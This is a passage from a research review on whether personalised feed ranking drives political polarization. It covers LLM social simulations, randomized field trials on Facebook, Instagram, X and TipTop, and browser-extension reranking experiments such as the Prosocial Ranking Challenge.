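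Seemingly trivial choices in a simulation's design can matter just as much. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Rewriting the same persona in a different format changed one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by 1. In a simulated social network, the results for polarization depended on how like-minded the starting connections were and on which users had the most connections. Ye and colleagues ran every condition 30 times and treated each run as one observation. D'Ignazi and colleagues would have needed about 15,000 people to do the same with live rankings and human participants.

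Some simulations also let opinions change. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) had 100 simulated users discuss remote work and placed their opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. They measured polarization as the variance of opinions, which reaches 1 when users divide evenly between the two ends. Without recommendations, polarization ended at 0.64. Recommending posts or new connections, mostly between users who were similar or shared contacts, added 0.05 to 0.12. Part of this increase came from users seeing more posts, and when the number of posts seen was the same, recommendations added 0.04 to 0.08.

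These results fit the view that personalisation adds to an existing division. But the language models were instructed that a post they agreed with could make their view more extreme, and that a hostile one could push them further away. The simulation therefore shows what could happen if people react this way, but isn't independent evidence that they do.

Simulations deserve more trust when researchers check them against experiments on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a team that included researchers at Meta tested three ways of getting 13,835 simulated users to engage with verified news. Moving news to prominent places in the feed worked better than adding more of it or having celebrities recommend it. Adding news had effects in the same direction as in a similar experiment on people. This is encouraging, but the team did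 not check the other two methods this way, including the one that worked best.

### How the results fit together

D'Ignazi et al. and Liu et al. agree that changing the order or mix of items changes what people choose. Only Liu et al. measured attitudes.

Larooij and Törnberg's result is also compatible with the claim about personalisation, since the main model produces a gap even under a shared ranking. Their simulation did not include a ranking fitted to each user's own side, so it can't show whether one would have made the division worse. It is evidence against the stronger claim that personalised ranking is the only cause of political division online, but weak evidence because it relies on personas.

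The experiments differ more seriously on how strongly people prefer their own side. Germano and colleagues assume in their simulations that, without any ranking, about 70% of clicks would go to a user's own side, which is 20 percentage points above an even split. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random. One reason may be that they saw only a thumbnail, a channel name and a view count. In a separate test, people could guess a video's political side from this information better than chance, but not reliably. D'Ignazi and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw a label next to every headline.

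A ranking can learn to separate the camps only if they click on different things. If users often can't tell which side a post is on, personalisation based on clicks should widen the gap more slowly than D'Ignazi and colleagues' results suggest. On real feeds, how easily users can tell probably varies. A post from a well-known politician is as clear as any label, while a video from an unfamiliar account may not be.

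Other differences from real platforms could make the measured effects too large or too small. Paid participants who must choose one of ten political articles can't ignore politics or close the app, which probably exaggerates how much a ranking changes people's political reading. But the test platforms also leave out friends, habits, and creators who adapt their posts to the ranking, and any of these could make the effects larger over time. Liu and colleagues' recommendations also depended only on the last video, whereas a real feed can use months of a person's behaviour.

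The biggest gap in the evidence on attitudes is about long-term effects. An effect of 0.01 per session would have been too small for Liu and colleagues to detect. If such effects lasted and added up, ten sessions would move someone by 0.1, twice the largest effect of slanted recommendations that they found. If each effect wore off by the next day, years of use might change nothing. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities from a single session, so they have to follow people for longer, preferably on the feeds they already use.

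## Field experiments that compare personalised with less personalised feeds

Between 2018 and 2023, several research teams changed the feeds of real users on Facebook, Instagram, X and a large Indian platform, and followed them for between seven weeks and almost a year. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so later differences between the groups most likely come from the feeds. The changes usually affected how long people spent on the platform and what they saw, but rarely affected their political attitudes. Researchers disagree about how much the findings on attitudes prove.

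None of the teams could adjust λ directly. The trial that came closest took place in India.

### Removing personal recommendations

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) describes an experiment on "TipTop", a pseudonym for a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users. TipTop users follow few accounts, so most of what they see comes from recommendations. From 10 February 2023 until the end of the year, the platform stopped personalising the feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users and kept about 6 million others as a control group. Users in both groups did not know about the experiment, although they had accepted such tests in the terms of use. Kalra analysed 231,814 of them, all active users of the Hindi version.

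TipTop normally describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers and recommends posts that match it. For the treated users, it replaced this list with random numbers close to the average for all users. The resulting feed was more like an average user's feed than a random one, though Kalra calls it random. In the main model, this is close to lowering λ from a high value to 0.

In the first month, treated users spent 35% less time on the platform than the control group, which averaged nearly 7 hours, and viewed 14% fewer posts.

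To study exposure, Kalra used a Google classifier to find "toxic" posts and focused on those attacking India's Muslim minority. The effect depended on how many toxic posts people had viewed before the experiment:

| Earlier viewing of toxic posts | Toxic posts viewed in a month, personalised feed | Toxic posts viewed in a month, feed without personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 38 | 19 |
| Lowest | 10 | 13 |
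| All users | 19 | 14 |

The gap between the two extreme groups shrank from 28 posts to about 6. The two-ranking model predicts this, with a taste for toxic posts in place of a political side. However, about half of the average fall in toxic posts viewed came from people viewing fewer posts of any kind. The toxic share of what they viewed fell from 7.7% to about 6.5%.

Treated users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. The users who had viewed the most toxic posts also cut their use of TipTop the most and reported spending more time on other platforms, so some of the harm may have moved there.

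Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users and found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. The survey was large enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. But the two waves with the better response rates (about 40%) took place after the experiment ended, so a short-lived effect could have faded by then.

### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known trials took place during the American presidential election of 2020, when academics from several universities worked with researchers at Meta. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation to take part and that 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed. From 24 September to 23 December, the team gave some volunteers an altered feed and left others with the usual one. It tested three changes:

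- A chronological feed, on both Facebook and Instagram.
- A Facebook feed without reshares, meaning posts that friends, groups or Pages had passed on from someone else.
- A Facebook feed with fewer posts from "like-minded" friends, groups and Pages, whose politics matched the user's own according to a Meta classifier.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the like-minded trial, which had 23,377 participants. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), a statement from the research team, gives the main results of the other two trials.

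Only the chronological feed removed personalised ranking. The like-minded trial kept it but pushed the user's own side down. Removing reshares is closer to a change in η, the weight on highlights, because a reshare is an endorsement that puts a post in front of more people. These are the results for Facebook:

| | Usual feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
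| Daily time, compared with the average US user | +73% | +37% | +64% | No significant change from usual feed |
| Share of posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of posts from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Difference between these shares, in percentage points | 33.0 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 8.3 |

The volunteers were heavy users. They spent 73% more time than the average user with the algorithmic feed and 37% more with the chronological feed, so the chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth. (Iyer's summary gives the fall as 73%, which mistakes the comparison with average users for the comparison between feeds.) Users given the chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less. Iyer reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, so some of the time went to competitors.

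The last row of the table is a rough measure of how one-sided people's feeds were. It resembles consumption polarization, but counts what people saw rather than what they clicked on. The chronological feed reduced it by only 11%. Facebook's ranking therefore made feeds more one-sided, but most of the one-sidedness remained without it, because people mainly had friends, groups and Pages on their own side.

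The chronological feed had mixed effects on the quality of content. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, but political content rose by 15%, and content from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6% of the feed, rose by 69%. The effects on Instagram were smaller, and uncivil posts there did not decrease. Removing reshares cut untrustworthy content by 31%, but it also cut political news by more than half and reduced participants' knowledge of the news.

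In the like-minded trial, the average treated user saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. Posts from neutral sources replaced more of the missing posts than those from opposing sources did. Time on Facebook fell by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to just above 0. (An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about its 54th percentile.) Making feeds much less one-sided therefore barely reduced the time users spent on Facebook, which fits Baumann and colleagues' result that a platform can add variety while losing little engagement.

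Users still preferred posts from their own side. They clicked on and liked fewer like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer, but they became 0.13 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.17) more likely to comment on or reshare each one they saw. TipTop's users reacted similarly when toxic posts became scarcer.

None of the three trials significantly changed affective polarization or people's positions on issues. Nyhan and colleagues, who give the most detail, found that seven of their eight main measures of attitudes moved by no more than 0.03 standard deviations, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. The largest estimate, 0.056, was for how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were slightly more partisan on this measure, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nyhan and colleagues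 also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trials started with people who already had a ranked feed and removed something from it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing algorithmic ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on either For You, the algorithmic feed, or Following, which was then chronological. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 had used For You. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to keep their feed or switch.

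The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Those marked "about" follow from the published P-values.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 (about −0.03 to 0.06) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (about −0.04 to 0.03) | 0.00 (about −0.03 to 0.03) |

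Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who moved to For You considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Of those who moved, 41% viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33% of those who stayed.

Switching the algorithm off did not undo these effects. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance or sample size, because the group that could switch off was three times as large. The two effects add up to 0.14, nearly three times the standard error, whereas equal and opposite effects would add up to about zero.

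Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Users who moved to For You became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. The researchers also recorded what these users would have seen on the chronological feed after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who tries For You and then returns to the chronological feed therefore sees a different mix of posts than before. If Facebook's algorithm had shaped whom people followed in the same way, switching it off for three months in 2020 would have come too late to show its effect.

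This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The Nature Asia press release therefore overstated the finding by reporting that the shift persists after users return to a chronological feed. The evidence comes from two different groups, one of which had deliberately chosen the chronological feed. Users in that group were slightly older and more often had a college education. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it.

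The experiment is also weaker evidence about personalisation than it may seem, because For You differed from the chronological feed in several ways at once. Posts on For You had nearly five times as many likes on average, more came from activists, and 11% came from news outlets, compared with 27% on the chronological feed. For You also favoured conservative posts for everyone. The conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw was 5.4% on the chronological feed and 9.3% on For You. For Republicans and independents, it was 52.4% and 54.2%.

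The gap between the two groups narrowed slightly, from 47 points to 45, when the algorithm was on. This is the opposite of what happened on Facebook and of what the claimed trade-off predicts, probably because For You adds popular posts from strangers. Posts by activists were an exception, as For You showed both groups more of these, especially from their own side. Still, the change in opinions seems to have come more from a slant that everyone received than from separate feeds driving the two groups apart.

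Republicans and Democrats may still have moved apart. When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, they found that Republicans and independents had become more conservative and that Democrats had hardly changed. They warn that the sample is too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, a feed can divide people even when both sides see the same content, because one side is more willing to believe it.

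### Adding news from the other side

An earlier experiment changed the pool of posts and left the ranking to Facebook. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2020; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021), Levy recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018. At the end of a survey, Levy offered a random third of them subscriptions to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, another third subscriptions to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, and the rest nothing. About half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet.

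The offer changed what people read outside Facebook as well as on it. Levy tracked the browsing of 1,835 participants for two weeks. The news sites visited by the two groups that received offers differed in slant by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. This is a large effect for a single offer that people could refuse. It suggests that many people read whatever news is in front of them rather than seeking out their own side's version to compensate.

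About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Those offered the other side's outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on affective polarization than those offered their own side's. Among people who subscribed, the estimated effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and the gap between their feelings towards the two parties was about 1 degree smaller on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, that gap grew by between 4 and 11 degrees in the United States from 1996 to 2016, depending on the survey sample. Levy found no effect on opinions about political issues.

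People who received an offer were slightly less likely than the control group to answer the second survey (46% against 49%). Levy therefore relies on comparing the two groups that received offers, which had similar response rates. This makes the result more trustworthy but leaves some doubt about whether opposing news reduced dislike or like-minded news increased it.

Levy's most direct evidence on personalisation is that people who newly subscribed to outlets from the other political side on Facebook saw far fewer posts from them than people who subscribed to outlets on their own side. The ranking therefore removed some of the variety that users had asked for. Levy concludes that such algorithms may increase polarization by limiting exposure to news that reduces dislike of the other side. But the experiment could not measure what effect the posts that users never saw would have had.

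In the like-minded trial of 2020, Nyhan and colleagues changed feeds far more and found no effect on dislike, which seems to contradict this argument. But Levy added professional news from well-known opposing outlets, with the reader's agreement, while the 2020 trial reduced posts of every kind from like-minded sources, including family photographs, and replaced many of them with posts from neutral sources. The arguments in the opposing news stories may matter more than the political balance of the whole feed.

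### Why feeds change more than attitudes

The trials give fairly good evidence for one side of the claimed trade-off, that personalised ranking increases engagement. People spent less time on TipTop and Facebook without personalised ranking, and X users engaged more when they switched it on. Only TipTop's experiment comes close to isolating the effect of personalisation, but it also found the largest effect.

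The findings on what people see are less consistent. Removing personalisation made different users' feeds much more similar on TipTop and slightly more similar on Facebook, but on X the feeds of the two political groups were slightly more similar with the algorithm on than with it off. The results depend heavily on what replaces the personalised feed. On TipTop the replacement was something like an average feed, while on Facebook and X it was a feed that users had built by choosing whom to follow.

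Attitudes changed in only two of the experiments. Levy found a small change in dislike of the other party but none in opinions, whereas Gauthier and colleagues, studying X, found a change in opinions but none in dislike. They could easily have missed an effect on dislike as small as Levy's, because their confidence interval includes values of that size.

One reason for the weak effects is that politics makes up little of what people see. For the median American Facebook user in 2020, only 6.9% of the posts viewed were political. The volunteers saw more, about 13.5%. If 13.5% of the like-minded posts that the 2020 trial removed were political, each treated user lost only about seven political posts a day. People also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites, and few change their minds in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

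Another reason may be that reducing exposure to something does not have the equal and opposite effect of increasing it. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it for ethical reasons, and they warn that adding more might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them. The asymmetry on X makes this warning more credible.

Feeds can affect how much people dislike the other party. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that changed this dislike by moving hostile political posts up or down in X's feed. They also point out that people who stopped using Facebook in a 2018 study became less polarized. Switching off an algorithm is a milder treatment than quitting, because people still see posts from the accounts they follow.

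### How long is long enough

The first objection to the null results is that three months is too short. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the 2020 project, raised this possibility in the Center for Social Media and Politics' statement and noted that the platforms had existed for many years. Most participants had presumably formed their views and built their friend lists long before the experiment began.

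Two findings weaken this objection a little. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between newer and long-time Facebook users. Kalra's treatment lasted almost eleven months without a detectable change in attitudes, although it took place in a different country and on a platform where politics is the least popular subject.

The X experiment shows that some opinions can change within seven weeks, so a short trial can detect an effect. But like Liu and colleagues' single sessions, it can't show whether effects too small to detect add up over the years. The trials are evidence against a large, fast effect on the average user, but they provide very little evidence about a slow one.

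### Meta's temporary changes to the ranking

A second dispute is about what the 2020 trials compared. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the chronological-feed paper did not report these changes. The "usual" feed in that trial therefore differed from the one Facebook's users had in ordinary times.

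Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. This matters because content from such outlets was much more common in the trial's chronological feed, which made the algorithm seem to protect users against it.

The emergency measures might explain part of that result. The period of lower exposure covered 51 of the trial's 91 days, so by a rough calculation it would have reduced the average share of untrustworthy content in the usual feed by about 13%. Without that reduction, the chronological feed would have contained about 46% more untrustworthy content than the usual one, instead of 69% more. This estimate assumes that the measures caused the whole fall and did not affect the chronological feed, and it ignores differences in how the two teams defined untrustworthy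 sources.

Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's invited independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The paper's authors replied with their own letter. As Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge, the original paper had already warned that the results might differ under another ranking system.

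The objection is stronger against the findings on exposure than against those on attitudes. Untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of the usual feed, so a somewhat larger share would probably not have turned a null result into a large effect. In the trials of reshares and like-minded posts, the treated and control groups both had Facebook's ranking, so the measures could affect both. Still, Meta has never published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures, and nobody can rule out that some of them made the usual feed less divisive in other ways.

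The episode also shows how much outside researchers depend on the company they study. Wagner called the 2020 studies rigorous but, according to Iyer, also said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by working without X's help, but they had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and they could not tell whether X changed its algorithm during the experiment.

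### What trials of individuals cannot detect

The most basic objection to all of these experiments is that changing one person's feed leaves everyone else's as it was. The like-minded trial treated only about one in 20,000 of Facebook's American users. The treated users' friends still had the usual feed, which influenced what those friends read, reshared and talked about.

Suppose that ranking raises dislike of the other party by 0.02 standard deviations through each user's own feed, and by another 0.10 through the angrier posts and conversations of everyone else. A trial compares treated users with a control group that lives among the same people, so the 0.10 affects both groups and cancels out. The researchers would report an effect of 0.02, although changing the ranking for everyone would have an effect of 0.12. These numbers are invented, and the effect through other people could equally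 be zero or have the opposite sign.

Clementson's November 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, applies this reasoning to the people who write the posts. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience. Politicians, activists and ordinary users notice what does well and produce more of it, so over time the pool of posts changes for everyone, including people with a chronological feed. In Clementson's view, ranking can therefore seriously harm public debate even if its effects on individual opinions are weak.

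Kalra presents the small share of users treated as a strength. TipTop changed the feeds of only 1% of its users, so creators had no reason to post differently, and the experiment could isolate how people respond to a new selection from an unchanged pool of content. This design is suited to learning what users want, but not to predicting the effects of a government ban on personalisation, because creators would then adapt to the new ranking.

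Clementson's argument is about ranking by engagement in general, and it doesn't establish whether personalisation increases or reduces partisanship. Personalisation may make creators more partisan if they need to please only their own side. But in Kanik and Hakobyan's model, users with moderate views stop pretending to be partisan once the platform shows their posts to people who agree with them. A chronological feed would also create incentives, since it rewards those who post most often.

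To settle this, researchers would need to change the ranking for whole communities at once, including the people who post in them, or study what happened when a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Larger samples of individual users would not be enough.

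## Field experiments with rankings designed to reduce polarization

A platform can keep a ranked feed and still try to reduce polarization by changing how it ranks posts, for example by moving insults down or favouring posts that both political camps like. If people then become less hostile to the other side and use the site as much as before, the platform can reduce polarization without losing engagement.

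Researchers can test such rankings without a platform's help. As *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains, volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts posts, rescores them and reorders them before they appear on screen. The method works only on the platforms' websites, not in their phone apps.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what ranking by engagement adds to a feed, which can help in designing a better ranking. For each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read both sets, mixed together, and answered questions about each tweet.

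All of the following differences, in standard deviations, are statistically significant:

| Outcome | Engagement-based timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt after political tweets | +0.37 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
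| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The engagement-based timeline was angrier but slightly less one-sided. In the chronological timeline, 48% of political tweets came from the reader's own side and 11% from the other side, a gap of 37 percentage points. In the engagement-based timeline, the figures were 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar narrowing on X later that year. A more balanced feed can therefore still make people like the other side less.

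These feelings are immediate reactions to single tweets, and Milli and colleagues did not test whether they last. The researchers also note that the algorithm may have influenced the chronological timeline, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

### Ranking by what users say they want

The last two rows of the table show a conflict between what people do and what they say they want. Twitter's own tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. But Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. By this measure, users only slightly preferred the engagement-based timeline overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and considered preferences would predict this conflict.

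Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on these answers. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines.

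An invented example shows how this can happen. A reader sees eight political posts, four from each side, and half of each side's posts insult the other side. The reader says yes to all four posts from their own side and to the two civil posts from opponents, but no to the two that insult the reader's side. The feed then shows four posts picked at random from the six that got a yes. On average, two-thirds of the posts shown will come from the reader's own side, up from half. A third will be insults, down from half, but all of them will be aimed at opponents.

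A small change to the rule, breaking ties in favour of civil posts, can prevent this. The reader in the example then gets two civil posts from each side and no insults. When Milli and colleagues tried such a rule on their data, it greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side.

Nobody used either simulated timeline, so their effect on engagement is unknown. The pool also held only 20 tweets, about half of them picked by the engagement-based ranking. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. Still, the result suggests that ranking by stated preferences may not cure one-sided feeds, since some people want one-sidedness on reflection as well as on impulse. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later studied the feeds of 715 American X users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value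 tensions*. They trace the mismatch between feeds and users' stated values to tensions within engagement itself.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts cause dislike of the other party in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Most of the figures here come from their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model read the political posts in people's For You feeds on X and flagged any that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The approach builds on *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists'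 measures of antidemocratic attitudes into goals for a ranking.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. In July and August 2024, they used X with their normal feed for three days, then took part in one of two experiments for seven days. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, it inserted extra flagged posts that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

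| | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while scrolling, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Share of posts liked, control and treated | 4.96% and 4.15% | 4.48% and 5.46% |
| Share of posts reshared, control and treated | 0.74% and 0.46% | 0.52% and 1.07% |

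Piccardi and colleagues say the changes in warmth were about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say how long the effect on warmth lasted. The effect on anger no longer showed in the final survey.

The two treatments differed greatly in size. Before the experiment, participants saw about 17 flagged posts a day. By a rough calculation, one treated group then saw 15 fewer a day and the other saw 4 more, yet their feelings changed by similar amounts. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' warning that adding polarizing content may have a larger effect than removing it. But the confidence intervals are wide, and the extra posts may have stood out because they came from other participants' feeds.

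In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on engagement, but this is weak evidence that there was none. When flagged posts were moved down, people liked 16% fewer of the posts they saw and reshared 38% fewer, and both rates rose when the extension added flagged posts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a report on the published version, people with the less hostile feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. This experiment therefore suggests that a less hostile feed slightly reduces engagement.

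### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They held a competition for new rankings, selected three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two rankings of their own. The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. Their extension randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group with the platforms' usual order. Because the rankings started at different times, people had used them for only about three to four months when they answered the final survey in January.

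Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. They used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that judge a text for six "bridging" qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging sorted posts by the average of these six scores. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted points for harmful qualities:

Score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

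Here "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, while "toxicity" includes insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a moving personal story ends by blaming a whole ethnic group, and scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity. A polite question scores 0.4 for bridging and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging puts the story first, 0.6 to 0.4, but with the subtractions the question comes first, 0.4 to 0.2.

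The other three rankings brought in posts from outside the user's feed:

- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both sides would probably like. A language model estimated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. Only posts with at least 3 from both could appear.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that a language model found ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
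- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, and the extension matched their topics to what the user usually saw.

Diverse Approval is the clearest case of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. It scores each post by the lower of the two sides' ratings. Setting λ to 0 in the two-ranking model instead gives both sides one shared ranking, in which a post with 100 clicks from the left and none from the right beats a post with 45 from each side. If only the lower number counts, the second post ranks higher, with 45 against 0. X uses the same basic idea in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts.

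### Effects on polarization

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization with an index of how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they were having friends in it. In the table, polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. A dagger (†) marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit | Time on all three | User experience |
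|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† | −0.06 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 | +0.06 | −0.064† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 | −0.30† | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.068† |
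| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† | −0.19 | −0.038† |

The pooled effect on polarization is very small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the fall would undo about two and a half years of growth. But the thermometer result alone is not significant at the 5% level, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.1.

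The evidence that the index fell at all is moderate. The p-value is about 0.02, but the index was one of ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in user experience meets that threshold, so there is stronger evidence that the rankings made the platforms slightly less pleasant than that they reduced polarization. However, Stray and colleagues had committed in advance to pooling the five rankings, and all five estimates point in the same direction. Levy's experiment with opposing news also found an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. The differences between the five rankings are too small and uncertain to show which works best.

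*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's summary, suggests that the 2020 Meta trials found no effect because they tested different algorithms. A simpler explanation is that the trial by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an effect of 0.03 or 0.04.

The summary also compares the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but they measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, about half of the change seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party. If the thermometer change split the same way, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees.

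In the Challenge, Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge, although that was its main purpose. They report a rise in trust in other people, but the survey question runs from 0 for trust to 100 for caution, and they don't state whether they reversed the scale before analysing the answers.

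A small effect could still matter if a platform applied the ranking to everyone. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce hostility between parties, mostly single sessions, reduced it by an average of 5.4 degrees. It is unclear how long those effects last, whereas a ranking can run indefinitely. The treatment was also weak, because participants spent less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms' websites, while about half reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day. Most of what they saw on their phones stayed the same. The effect might be larger if the ranking covered phones too, but nobody has tested this.

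### Effects on engagement

Stray and colleagues report that, for the five rankings combined, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit but rose by 11% on X. Total time on the three platforms fell by 2%, with a confidence interval from a 5% fall to almost no change. Their paper's title says the rankings work "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is fair if it means without a large loss, though a platform funded by advertising might still care about losing 2%.

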